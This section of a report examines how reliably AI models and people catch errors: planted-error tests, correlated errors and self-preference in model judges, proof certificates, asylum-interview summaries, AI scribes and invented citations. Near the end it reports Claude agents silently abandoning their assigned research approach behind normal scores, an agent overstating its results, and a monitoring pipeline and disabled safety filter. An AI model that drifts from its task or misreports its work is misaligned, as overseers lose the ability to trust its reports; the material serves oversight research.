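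## Tests of models as checkers on their own

In most of the experiments so far, a person looked at every text. An office with thousands of reports may instead have a model check them all and pass only the suspicious ones to a person. As in the manager's triage, the person then misses any error in a report the model doesn't pass on, so the model's catch rate limits the person's.

### How researchers score a checking model

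Researchers usually measure a model's catch rate with planted errors, as they do for human reviewers. To account for false alarms, they often report precision, the share of flags that point to real errors.

Precision depends on how common errors are as well as on the model. If a model flags 60 percent of the manager's 20 flawed reports and 5 percent of the 180 sound ones, she receives 12 correct flags and 9 false alarms, a precision of 57 percent. If only 2 of the 200 reports were flawed, the same model would produce about one correct flag and ten false alarms. Precision measured on texts full of planted errors can therefore be much higher than precision on ordinary texts. The measured figure can also be too low, because many tests count a flag on a real mistake that nobody planted as a false alarm.

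Planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones. An inserted sentence often fits badly with the sentences around it. Researchers also tend to change one statement and leave the rest alone, so something elsewhere still contradicts it. If someone altered only the yearly cost in the supplier report, it would no longer match the monthly fee on page 31. But a writer who had misread the price list would probably use the wrong cost throughout.

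### Two tests in which models missed almost everything

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Each error contradicted something else in the paper or one of its figures. Two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, reviewed the papers under different conditions. Because each error went through 72 reviews, Alharbi treated its results as a single cluster rather than as 72 independent results.

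With an ordinary request for a review, the models found 12.1 percent of the planted errors. Adding an instruction to cross-check the numbers and figures raised this to 22.2 percent. Alharbi scored the reviews only against the planted errors, so it is unclear how many false alarms the instruction caused.

The catch rate varied greatly by type of error. These are results for three of the types, from reviews of the text without its figures and with the ordinary request:

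| Planted error | Qwen2.5-VL | Pixtral-Large |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid statistical claim, such as calling a result significant at p = 0.08 | 28% | 67% |
| Number that contradicts the results or a table | 1% | 36% |
| Reversed trend, such as accuracy falling where the tables show it rising | 0% | 0% |

A reader can recognise an error of the first type from one sentence, but recognising the other two types requires comparing distant parts of the paper. The manager's wrong cost is an error of the second type. Pixtral-Large may have had an advantage, because it also proposed the errors and judged whether each review found them. Alharbi rechecked 63 of those judgements and agreed with 92.1 percent of them.

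The models found fewer errors and gave higher scores when they were given the figures. Half of the reviews they wrote without seeing the figures described figures anyway. The models caught errors at about the same rate whether a paper was anonymous, attributed to a famous university or attributed to an invented, obscure-sounding one.

The scores would also have helped little with triage. Human reviewers gave clearly rejected papers an average of 3.4 out of 10 and clearly accepted ones 6.8. When the models saw only the text, they gave both groups between 7.0 and 7.2. Both models were well behind the leading ones by the time the audit appeared in August 2026, so these rates don't show what a current model would catch.

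Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an even older model, did worse when Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025) tested it in autumn 2024 for *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)*. A researcher had copied details from ten documents on health and urban planning into a table. The team introduced 39 deliberate errors and asked the model to compare the table with the documents, and it found two of the errors.

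The model approved nine of ten wrong publication dates. It also approved 40 cells whose contents the researchers had moved to the wrong column or the wrong document's row, and cited page numbers for them. Some of those page numbers may have been accurate, since a passage in the wrong column still comes from the right document. But in two other cases, the model cited page numbers for random sentences that were not in the document. A reader who saw the page numbers would reasonably assume that the model had checked those pages.

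Stewart-Evans and colleagues deliberately kept their approach simple, using one prompt for five documents and many tasks. Smaller tasks might have produced better results even with this model.

### Planted errors and real errors compared

In October 2026, Teo, Yamada and colleagues, including researchers at the company Sakana AI, published *Beyond Imitation*. They used a model to map how the claims in 257 AI papers depended on one another. They then planted 1,164 contradictions, one per copy of a paper, some in a main claim and others in details several steps away from a main claim. This let them measure whether a checker catches the errors that matter most.

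The researchers' own system, built on Claude Sonnet 4, outlines a paper, takes detailed notes and then writes a review. It wrote four reviews of each paper, and a contradiction counted as caught if any of the four identified it. The system caught more than 70 percent of contradictions in main claims, about four times as many as the next best system, but a smaller share of those in less central claims. Part of its lead came from the underlying model, since an older system also improved considerably when the researchers switched it from GPT to Claude.

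The real errors came from papers that their authors had withdrawn from arXiv with a comment explaining what was wrong. The same system identified the stated reason in 16.1 percent of these papers, or 26.1 percent if a similar concern counted. The three older systems scored 2.4 to 9.0 percent by the stricter standard. All four systems did worse on real errors than on planted ones.

Human raters looked at 50 of the planted contradictions and found that 34 percent did not fit smoothly with the sentences around them, though only 8 percent sounded obviously AI-written. These telltale signs explain only part of the gap, because the two sets of papers also differed. Most of the withdrawn papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics, while the systems were designed to review machine-learning research. Some withdrawal comments were also so vague that a correct criticism might not match them.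 The result is a good reason to distrust a catch rate based on planted errors, but it can't be used to calculate a corrected rate.

### Stronger results with newer models

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, built a checker in which GPT-5 looks for objective mistakes in a paper, such as wrong formulas and miscalculated tables, and a second GPT-5 step removes false alarms. They ran it on 2,500 published AI papers for less than 50 cents each. It reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper.

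To measure precision, the researchers took 60 papers in which the checker had flagged at least one potentially serious mistake. It had flagged 316 possible mistakes in these papers, and the researchers confirmed 263, or 83.2 percent. The other 53 were false alarms, less than one per paper. The researchers judged the flagged mistakes themselves and could see the checker's reasoning, so they may have accepted some too easily. Many of the false alarms came from errors in converting the PDFs to text. In one case the software dropped a square root sign, and the checker flagged the resulting formula as wrong.

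To measure the catch rate, the team planted 90 mistakes in copies of five papers its members had co-written. The checker found 60 percent of them. It did somewhat better on formulas (66.7 percent) than on mistakes in the text (55.9 percent).

The study also shows that a reader who asks only for serious problems can miss some of them. The researchers rated 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes as serious, but the checker had labelled only 62 of those as serious. A filter that passed on only the mistakes with that label would have dropped the other 24, although the checker had found them. The checker's corrections also need review before anyone applies them, because 50 of the 207 fixes it proposed for confirmed mistakes were wrong or inadequate.

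| Test | Checking model | Errors | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stewart-Evans and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39 planted | 5% |
| Alharbi | Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large | 145 planted | 12%, or 22% with a checking instruction |
| Bianchi and colleagues | GPT-5 | 90 planted | 60% |
| Teo and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4, four reviews | Planted in main claims | Over 70% |
| Teo and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | Real, in withdrawn papers | 16% to 26% |

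The tests used different texts and scoring, so the table is not a ranking of models. Still, the two highest rates came from newer models that the researchers had set up to read closely or look for mistakes.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, published in May 2026, 45 scientists judged reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from the journals' human reviewers and three AI agents. They decided whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

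| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Weakest human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

GPT-5.2 was wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but its correct criticisms were more often important. Review length may explain some of the difference in importance, since the AI agents could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers averaged almost nine and often included small points.

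These percentages don't measure the share of flaws caught, because nobody knows how many flaws the 82 papers contained. A rough substitute is the share of the human reviewers' correct, significant and well-supported criticisms that the AI agents also made. This was 36.3 percent for one agent and 59.2 percent for all three together. An editor relying only on the three agents would have missed about two in five of these criticisms. Of the agents' own criticisms, 26 percent had no human counterpart, and about four fifths of those were correct.

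Adding more AI reviewers helped less than it might have, because they tended to make the same criticisms. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism in 21 percent of the pairs compared, while two human reviewers did so in about 3 percent.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices would have matched a third of the time. In a second set of 349 models, tested on mostly harder questions, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance.

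This differs from the correlation k in the earlier formula, which concerns how often two checkers fail on the same item. It matters because a checker that would have given the same wrong answer is likely to approve it. Kim and colleagues showed this by using one model's answers to mark those of other models. The marking model overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own were wrong.

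Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a measure that allows for accuracy. The adjustment is necessary because two good models agree often even if their errors are unrelated. If each is right 90 percent of the time, chance alone makes both right 81 percent of the time and both wrong 1 percent, or 82 percent agreement. The basic form of the measure is

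similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models actually agree on 91 percent of questions, their similarity is 0.09 ÷ 0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability each model gave to each option.

The researchers then had nine models judge whether other models' answers were correct. All nine gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. One Qwen model marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate. Both studies cover models from early 2025 or earlier. If the trend has continued, today's best models share more of their errors than those did.

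### Whether models favour their own text

A model may also rate text higher when it or another model in its family wrote it. This bias is hard to measure, because a model that rates its own answers higher may have written better ones. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, solved this by comparing how different judges rated the same answers. In all four families of open-weight models they tested, judges gave their own family's answers 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than the other judges did.

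The order in which the judge saw the two answers was a larger problem. Reversing it changed the winner in 55.4 percent of comparisons. Choosing at random would change the winner only half the time, so position was systematically influencing the judges. Someone who asks a model which of two reports is better should ask again with the order reversed.

Hiding the author's name removes only part of a model's favouritism towards its own work. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models judge selections rather than passages of text, so there was no writing style to recognise. The models did not favour their own selections when these were unlabelled. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, whether or not the label was true.

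*Verification Mirage* (2026) had models check answers to questions about medical images without telling them which model had written each answer. Each model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than wrong answers from other models, even after the analysis allowed for how convincing each model's errors were in general. If an office has a model check its own report, hiding who wrote it may not stop the model from accepting its own mistakes.

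### Whether a different company's model helps

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models as both writers and checkers. They measured how much more often the answers a checker accepted were right, compared with all answers. For example, if 70 percent of all answers are right and 85 percent of the accepted ones are, the gain is 15 points. Models gained the most from a checker in a different model family and the least from checking themselves. The more similar the writer's and checker's answers were, the more wrong answers the checker accepted.

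The strongest models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers, perhaps because they already check while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 percent of answers from one recent model family, compared with 1 to 2 percent from older ones. Checking helped more with logic and mathematics than with questions of fact, where the checker has to know the answer already.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports the most direct test of models as document reviewers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and five errors were then planted in each. Two separate reviews by the same model together found 42.7 percent of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 raised the total to 56.7 percent.

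It is less clear that this came from using a different company's model. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52.4 percent, and the mixed pair did not do significantly better, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. A cheaper model from a third company, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had no advantage over Claude. The scoring may also have been unfair to Claude, because it matched reviews to descriptions in Korean, and most of Claude's reviews in the main comparison were in English.

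The two models found partly different errors. In the main comparison, Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that both found. Both missed 65, more than the 54 or so expected if their misses were independent, which corresponds to a k of about 0.31. For tutorials, every setup with another company's model did better than every setup with Claude alone, but for code Claude's own review did best.

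A different model can also raise false alarms of its own. In Song's experiment, about 9 percent of the false alarms seemed to come from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, and most of these claimed that a real feature or tool did not exist. A manager using a model as a reviewer might see the same mistake with a supplier's new product.

Changing the evidence can help even if the model stays the same. *VeriHarness* (2026) describes a system in which a model compares several of its own attempts at a task, picks a claim on which they differ and looks up the source for that claim alone. The model had the same tools when it wrote the attempts, but no particular reason to use them on that claim. For the supplier report, asking the same model to look up one price in the price list would probably help more than asking another company's model to reread the report.

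### Proofs that a computer can check

Some texts can be checked without relying on a model's judgement. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 papers written by an AI model, with results on 372 mathematical problems. By the Xena Project's count, about 45 percent of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share of results with a complete certificate at 42 percent.

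The certificates use Lean, a programming language in which the author writes out a theorem and every step of its proof. A small program called the kernel then tests whether each step follows from the rules of logic and the accepted axioms. In the talk *Lean*, de Moura (2026), the system's chief architect, explains that other programs can check the exported proofs independently. The kernel's result doesn't depend on how well the proof is written or whether it resembles something the kernel would have produced. A second model reading the same proof could share the first one's blind spot, as the models in the previous tests often did.

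An author can leave gaps in a Lean proof, but people can search for them. For example, an author can write "sorry" in place of a missing step, and Lean will let the rest of the proof build on it. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* checked one release for this placeholder and found none in the ten main files.

If the code passes, the statement in the code is proved, but someone still has to check that it matches the statement in the paper. For example, suppose a person or model translating the conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes into Lean forgot the word "prime". The statement would then be that every even number above 2 is the sum of two numbers, which is true and very easy to prove. The kernel would accept the proof, and nothing in its output would reveal the missing word. Omissions in a summary are hard to spot for the same reason, but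 here the reader has to compare only a few lines and their definitions rather than a whole proof.

According to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed four days after OpenAI's release that the formal statements matched the original problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already withdrawn three of the 722 papers because of errors. OpenAI had also repaired 14 other proofs. A mathematician can read only the statement of a certified result and save line-by-line checking for the uncertified ones. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) adds that certified proofs let mathematicians build on a result without trusting its author or the journal.

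A check like this could cover little of the supplier report. A program could confirm that twelve monthly fees add up to the yearly cost, or that a quoted clause appears word for word in the contract, as the court assistant's program did with its quotations. Neither check would reveal the first-year exception.

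## Records from systems in use, surveys and failures found afterwards

Evidence about tools in everyday use comes mostly from spot checks, surveys and failures discovered by chance, because organisations seldom plant errors to see whether their staff catch them. This evidence is less controlled than an experiment, but it concerns people with real caseloads whose decisions have consequences.

### Summaries of asylum interviews

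The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, decides who receives asylum in the UK. Its caseworkers read the transcript of an interview with each applicant, which can be 50 pages or longer. Since April 2026, they have also had an AI summary of it. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, by the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, identifies the model as OpenAI's GPT-4o. The group wants the ministry to suspend the tool.

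The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week pilots in 2024. Caseworkers logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. Those who had a summary spent an average of 23 minutes (32 percent) less on the transcript. That implies about 72 minutes without the summary and 49 with it, so most caseworkers evidently still read much of the transcript.

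Ministers cite the 23 minutes and also say that caseworkers read every document. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, objects that the tool can save reading time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. This is probably too strong. Caseworkers told the evaluators that the summary refreshed their memory of a case, and someone who already knows the outline may read the whole transcript faster. But the time saved doesn't show whether caseworkers read faster or skipped pages.

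The pilot found no effect on the quality of decisions, but this finding applies only to summaries that experts had already screened. Technical specialists read every summary before the caseworkers did and removed the 9 percent that were inaccurate or lacked information.

The measure of quality was also weak, because the evaluators relied on the ministry's own checks of a sample of decisions. Tuckett (2026), the government's chief inspector of borders, examined those checks in *An inspection of asylum casework*. In the year to October 2025, senior staff rated only 38 percent of the quality assessments they re-examined as satisfactory. The inspectors calculated that 54 percent of decisions had met the quality standard, while the ministry's figure was 62 percent, and nobody could reconcile the two. With checks this unreliable, the evaluators could easily have missed a moderate effect of the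 tool, good or bad.

Six of the 26 caseworkers who answered the evaluation's survey (23 percent) were not fully confident in the summaries. In separate interviews, none of 11 caseworkers thought the summary had influenced their decisions. People in Wang and colleagues' shopping experiment underestimated how much a summary had influenced them, which gives some reason to doubt the interview answers.

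The pilot summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers left references out to keep the pilot simple, and some caseworkers said they saved little time as a result. By contrast, the assistant that Worledge and colleagues built for court files took the reader straight to the source line.

### What counted as a failed summary

After the tool went live, Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries from April to July 2026. According to Illingworth, 139 passed and 45 failed. The other 19 were presumably among those flagged for a second review. The specialists rechecked 56 failed or flagged summaries, and 30 of them failed.

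| | Pilot, 2024 | Live use, April to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | All | 203 |
| Grounds for rejection | Inaccurate or missing information | Not useful for getting oriented in the case, or a low score for factual consistency |
| Share rejected | 9% | 22% at first review, 15% after the second |

Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* quotes the campaigners' conclusion that the live failure rates are "significantly higher" than in the pilot. The rates are higher, but the two checks used different rules. In the pilot, specialists could reject a summary because information was missing. In the live check, they score whether a summary left out the most important facts, but a poor score on this cannot by itself make the summary fail. An omission can still lead to a fail if it makes the summary useless for orientation,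 but a clear, accurate summary that leaves out one threat against the applicant could pass. Because the live rule is more lenient on omissions and adds a test of usefulness, we can't tell from the figures whether the tool got worse.

Open Rights Group also objects that the specialists checked only 0.3 percent of the summaries. That percentage is an estimate, because the ministry has not disclosed how many summaries the tool wrote. It divides the 203 summaries checked by the roughly 70,000 cases the ministry would have handled in four months. The share checked hardly matters for measuring the failure rate. If the 203 were a random sample, the true failure rate at first review is between about 17 and 28 percent, whether the tool wrote 5,000 summaries or 70,000.

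A spot check protects only applicants whose summaries are sampled. In the pilot, specialists could stop any bad summary they recognised, but now almost all summaries reach the caseworker unchecked.

The Home Office replies that its caseworkers are the safeguard. In Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), a spokesperson says that trained caseworkers make the decisions and that the tools only help them navigate interview records and policy information. The ministry also says it monitors the tools regularly and will publish updated evaluations. Alex Norris, then the responsible minister, wrote in a parliamentary answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026) that caseworkers must read all the evidence about an applicant before deciding.

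Alsherif and Deen (2026) say in *AI in Asylum Decisions* that caseworkers do not have to verify the AI's output against the original. A caseworker can read both the summary and the transcript without comparing them, and the routine quality check covers whether she considered all the documents, not whether the summary was right. If she reads the transcript carefully, she has a good chance of noticing what the summary left out, but time pressure makes that less likely. In a survey for Tuckett's inspection, which predates the tool's launch, 84 percent of the caseworkers who responded believed that senior managers put quantity above quality.

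The applicant is best able to spot an omission because she knows what she said in the interview. She is allowed to correct the interview record, but the ministry doesn't tell her about the summary or show it to her.

Campaigners also question whether the tool saves time overall. Since April 2026, the ministry has made about 42 percent fewer initial decisions a month than in the same period of 2025, and the average wait between interview and decision has grown by 29 percent. These figures are weak evidence about the tool, because the backlog had already shrunk considerably by late 2025 and caseworkers had been leaving at 42 percent a year. Either could reduce the number of decisions.

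A break-even calculation like the manager's would need the share of decisions that a flawed summary changes, which nobody has measured. If it were one in 200, the ministry would save about 77 hours of reading (200 × 23 minutes) for each changed decision. Those hours would have to make up for the appeal and any harm to an applicant whom the ministry wrongly refused.

### Summaries of summaries

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has used summaries for triage. In October 2024, it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and it wanted to find people who misused this ability. Checking each request separately was not enough, because a single request to click a button may be a website test, but hundreds may be a scheme to defraud advertisers with fake clicks.

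*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes a two-level method. A model first summarises each interaction, which can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, in a few hundred tokens. The summary records what the user wanted, what happened and details such as the language used. The model then receives up to hundreds of these summaries at once, usually from a single user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report describes the types of use and any potential harm, assigns a level of harm and cites typical interactions.

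Staff use the harm levels to decide which reports to read. If a report seems to show misuse, they open the interactions it cites and a random sample of the user's other requests. The random sample is a useful precaution because the model might have selected only interactions that fit its conclusion. If staff confirm the misuse, they can warn or ban the user.

To validate the first level, staff compared summaries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the original interactions. They judged 96 percent of the summaries accurate enough for deciding whether there was harm, and 98 percent complete enough. Both figures include summaries with minor deficiencies.

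How much the remaining 2 percent matters depends on the kind of misuse. Suppose a user has 100 interactions and two of the summaries leave out something important. A fake-click scheme would still be obvious from the other 98. But if the user made one dangerous request among 99 harmless ones, an incomplete summary of that request would hide it from the report. Anthropic also runs classifiers, models that score each interaction separately, which may catch what the summary omits.

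The second level is harder to validate, as Sumers and colleagues acknowledge, because a report on a pattern of use contains more interpretation. Staff found the reports highly reliable and compared the harm levels with their own judgements. But in the workflow described, they opened the original interactions only after a report had pointed to misuse. This is a good test of false alarms but a poor test of the catch rate, because staff don't open the interactions of a user whose report looks innocent.

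The model flagged attempts to buy materials for explosives, although its instructions did not specifically mention them. Apart from activity by known testers, the worst misuse that staff found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. Sumers and colleagues call the method early research with room to improve. They keep the summarising model's exact instructions secret because a user who knew them could write requests designed to produce an innocent summary.

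### Doctors' ratings of their own AI-drafted notes

Thirty-one physicians volunteered for a pilot of an AI scribe at the University of California, Davis, health system in July and August 2024 and used it for 7,545 clinic notes. They rated 356 of the drafts, or 4.7 percent, for *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026). They marked four kinds of error and scored, from 0 to 5, the harm each could do if nobody corrected it. The last column shows drafts with an error that scored 4 or 5.

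| Error in the draft | Drafts affected | Drafts with a serious error |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Invented information | 11.5% | 2.5% |
| Something said in the visit but misattributed or included by accident | 9.3% | 1.4% |
| Bias | 1.1% | 0.6% |

Altogether, 19 drafts (5.3 percent) contained a serious error, such as a wrong dose or a diagnosis of diabetes in a patient who did not have it. If the same share of all 7,545 drafts had one, the total would be about 400. The true number could be quite different, because the physicians were enthusiastic volunteers and most rated fewer drafts than the researchers had asked for.

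The physicians left 143 of 960 drafts (14.9 percent) unedited. This doesn't prove carelessness, since they had found nothing wrong with 68 percent of the drafts they rated. Draft quality is a weaker explanation for the differences between physicians. One changed an average of 1.9 percent of the words and another 69.3 percent. Some of this variation must come from taste or specialty, but the researchers could not check the final notes for remaining errors, so nobody knows whether the physicians who edited least also missed the most errors.

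*Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2025 survey of 1,003 British general practitioners. An AI scribe was used by 141 of them, and 44 percent of these users said they found errors in 10 to 30 percent of the documents. About half of the users considered the errors minor or insignificant, while 14 percent reported errors with significant or critical implications. Users named consultations with several people in the room and patients with complex histories as the most common sources of problems.

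These are doctors' own estimates, and the researchers did not look at any documents. The respondents came from an online network for doctors, so they may have been keener on technology than their colleagues. Most of them used the same product, Heidi Health. 55 percent of the users rated the AI's documentation better than standard notes, so the errors were evidently tolerable to many of them.

### Why errors that users notice are a lower bound

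A user can report only the errors she notices. If she notices a share r of the flawed documents, then

share in which she finds errors = share that are flawed × r

Suppose a doctor finds errors in 20 percent of her notes. If she notices 60 percent of the flawed notes, 33 percent of her notes are flawed. If she notices only a third of them, as the physicians did with Biro and colleagues' planted errors, 60 percent are flawed. A doctor who hardly checks her notes would report few errors even if the tool made many, so a low error rate in a survey can't show whether the tool is good or its users are inattentive.

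The ratings from the Davis pilot have the same problem. The physicians rated drafts a median of 3.9 hours after the visit, checking them against memory instead of a transcript. They found omissions and inventions much less often than Williams and colleagues' reviewers, who checked GPT-4's emergency summaries against the source. The tools and documents differed, so the gap does not measure what the physicians missed, but it is in the direction one would expect if checking from memory catches fewer errors. Taylor and colleagues themselves recommend that future studies have several reviewers compare notes with recordings.

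Edits are also a poor record of errors. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* classified 713 passages that clinicians had changed. Of these, 40 percent involved tests and procedures, 30 percent symptoms and 27 percent medicines. The study sampled only edited text, so it could not capture a wrong dose that nobody noticed.

Official complaints leave out even more, because users also have to report what they notice. The Home Office's inbox for problems with its summaries received seven reports in four months. Even if the tool had written only 5,000 summaries in that time and 15 percent were unfit for use, caseworkers would have reported fewer than one in a hundred of the 750 bad ones.

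Users generally undercount errors, but some of what they report may not be an error. The physicians at Davis counted an omission whenever a draft lacked something they would have included, which may sometimes have been a matter of style. The reported figure is a lower bound only if such false alarms are fewer than the errors users miss.

### Failures that outsiders found

In July 2025, the Australian government published a 237-page report on automated penalties in the welfare system. It had agreed to pay the consultancy Deloitte 440,000 Australian dollars for the work. In October, the Associated Press reported that the document cited academic works that did not exist and quoted a passage that was not in the court judgment it named. Deloitte agreed to a partial refund. A corrected version disclosed the use of an OpenAI model, and the government said the recommendations had not changed.

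Reviewers at Deloitte and in the government had let the report through with the invented references in it. Chris Rudge, who studies health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found about 20 errors. The first one he noticed was a book that the report attributed to a professor at his university, on a subject outside her field. He knew her work, so he saw at once that something was wrong. A reader who didn't know her work would have had to look up the book, which takes a minute or two per reference.

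Invented citations have also turned up in many court filings. In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer used ChatGPT to find precedents for a claim against an airline. He asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, which is a version of "Is this correct?", and it said yes without giving him a passage to check. A colleague signed the filing without reading the cases. The airline's lawyers could not find them, and the judge imposed a fine of $5,000.

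Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions about filings that contain material invented by AI. It had more than 500 entries in November 2025. The count shows that the failure keeps recurring despite wide publicity, but it doesn't give a rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers have prepared with AI. The count can also grow while the average filing becomes more reliable, if more lawyers use AI or more opponents look for invented cases.

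Courts probably expose an unusually large share of these errors, because the opposing side has a strong motive to look up each citation and a case that doesn't exist is easy to recognise. Few people who read an office report have a similar motive to check it. The manager's supplier, for example, has no reason to tell her that her report understates its price, so she may not find out until the first bill arrives.

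Researchers also can't tell from such a case whether another procedure would have been better overall. Looking up every reference would certainly have exposed the invented book, but anyone can name the right check in hindsight. A reviewer who spent her only free hour on references might have missed a wrong figure in a table, and if that had caused the scandal, the lesson would have been to recalculate the tables. To compare two procedures, researchers have to try both on the same kind of document and include documents in which nothing went wrong.

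### Failures behind normal scores

An organisation can also overlook a problem that its own AI agents have written down in plain language. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 risk report, describes such a case. Several Claude agents shared a notebook while working on a safety research task. The researchers rarely dealt with the agents directly and followed the work through automatic scores, the agents' output and summaries.

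One agent had doubts about the task. It decided to refine existing methods instead of looking for new ones, and recorded this decision in the notebook. Other agents then did the same. The scores still looked normal. Three days later, someone thought progress was slower than expected, opened the notebook and found what had happened.

The scores may have been accurate, since they measured the quality of what the agents produced, and refined versions of old methods can score well. But no score measured whether the agents were still doing the work they had been given. The summaries may have mentioned the decision, but evidently nobody learned of it from them. The researchers discovered it only because they expected the work to go faster and opened the original record when it didn't.

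The incident lasted only three days and did not breach any of Anthropic's safety defences, but it matters because it could easily have lasted longer. If the agents had slowed down without writing the reason in the notebook, a researcher who opened it would have found nothing unusual. Access to the notebook would not have guaranteed an earlier discovery, since participants in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had full records of an agent's steps and still missed many wrong answers.

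An agent's report of its own results can also be too favourable. Suppose a research manager asks an agent to invent a method for training models that works as well as the best human one. The agent achieves only a small part of the human method's gain but presents the work as a success in its write-up. She can see the exaggeration if she has the human method's results for comparison, but with only the write-up she will overestimate the agent's success. A faithful summary of the write-up would repeat the exaggeration.

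Sometimes a check reports no problems because it isn't running. The same commentary on Anthropic's risk report describes a filter for dangerous biological requests that did not cover one stream of conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. The stream contained about 133 million conversations with some 50,000 people, mostly contractors' feedback sessions. A setting intended for internal tests had switched off both the filter's blocking and its record of suspicious conversations, so staff had no alerts to investigate. Anthropic later had a model scan the stored conversations, and staff read the 62 it marked as high-risk. They found no misuse that had given an attacker practical help.

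The commentary recommends regularly sending a known bad example through such a filter to see whether the filter flags it. An office could test its reviewers the same way by occasionally giving them a report with a planted error. If the manager's staff approved it, she would know that they miss some errors, which she could not have learned from a year without complaints.
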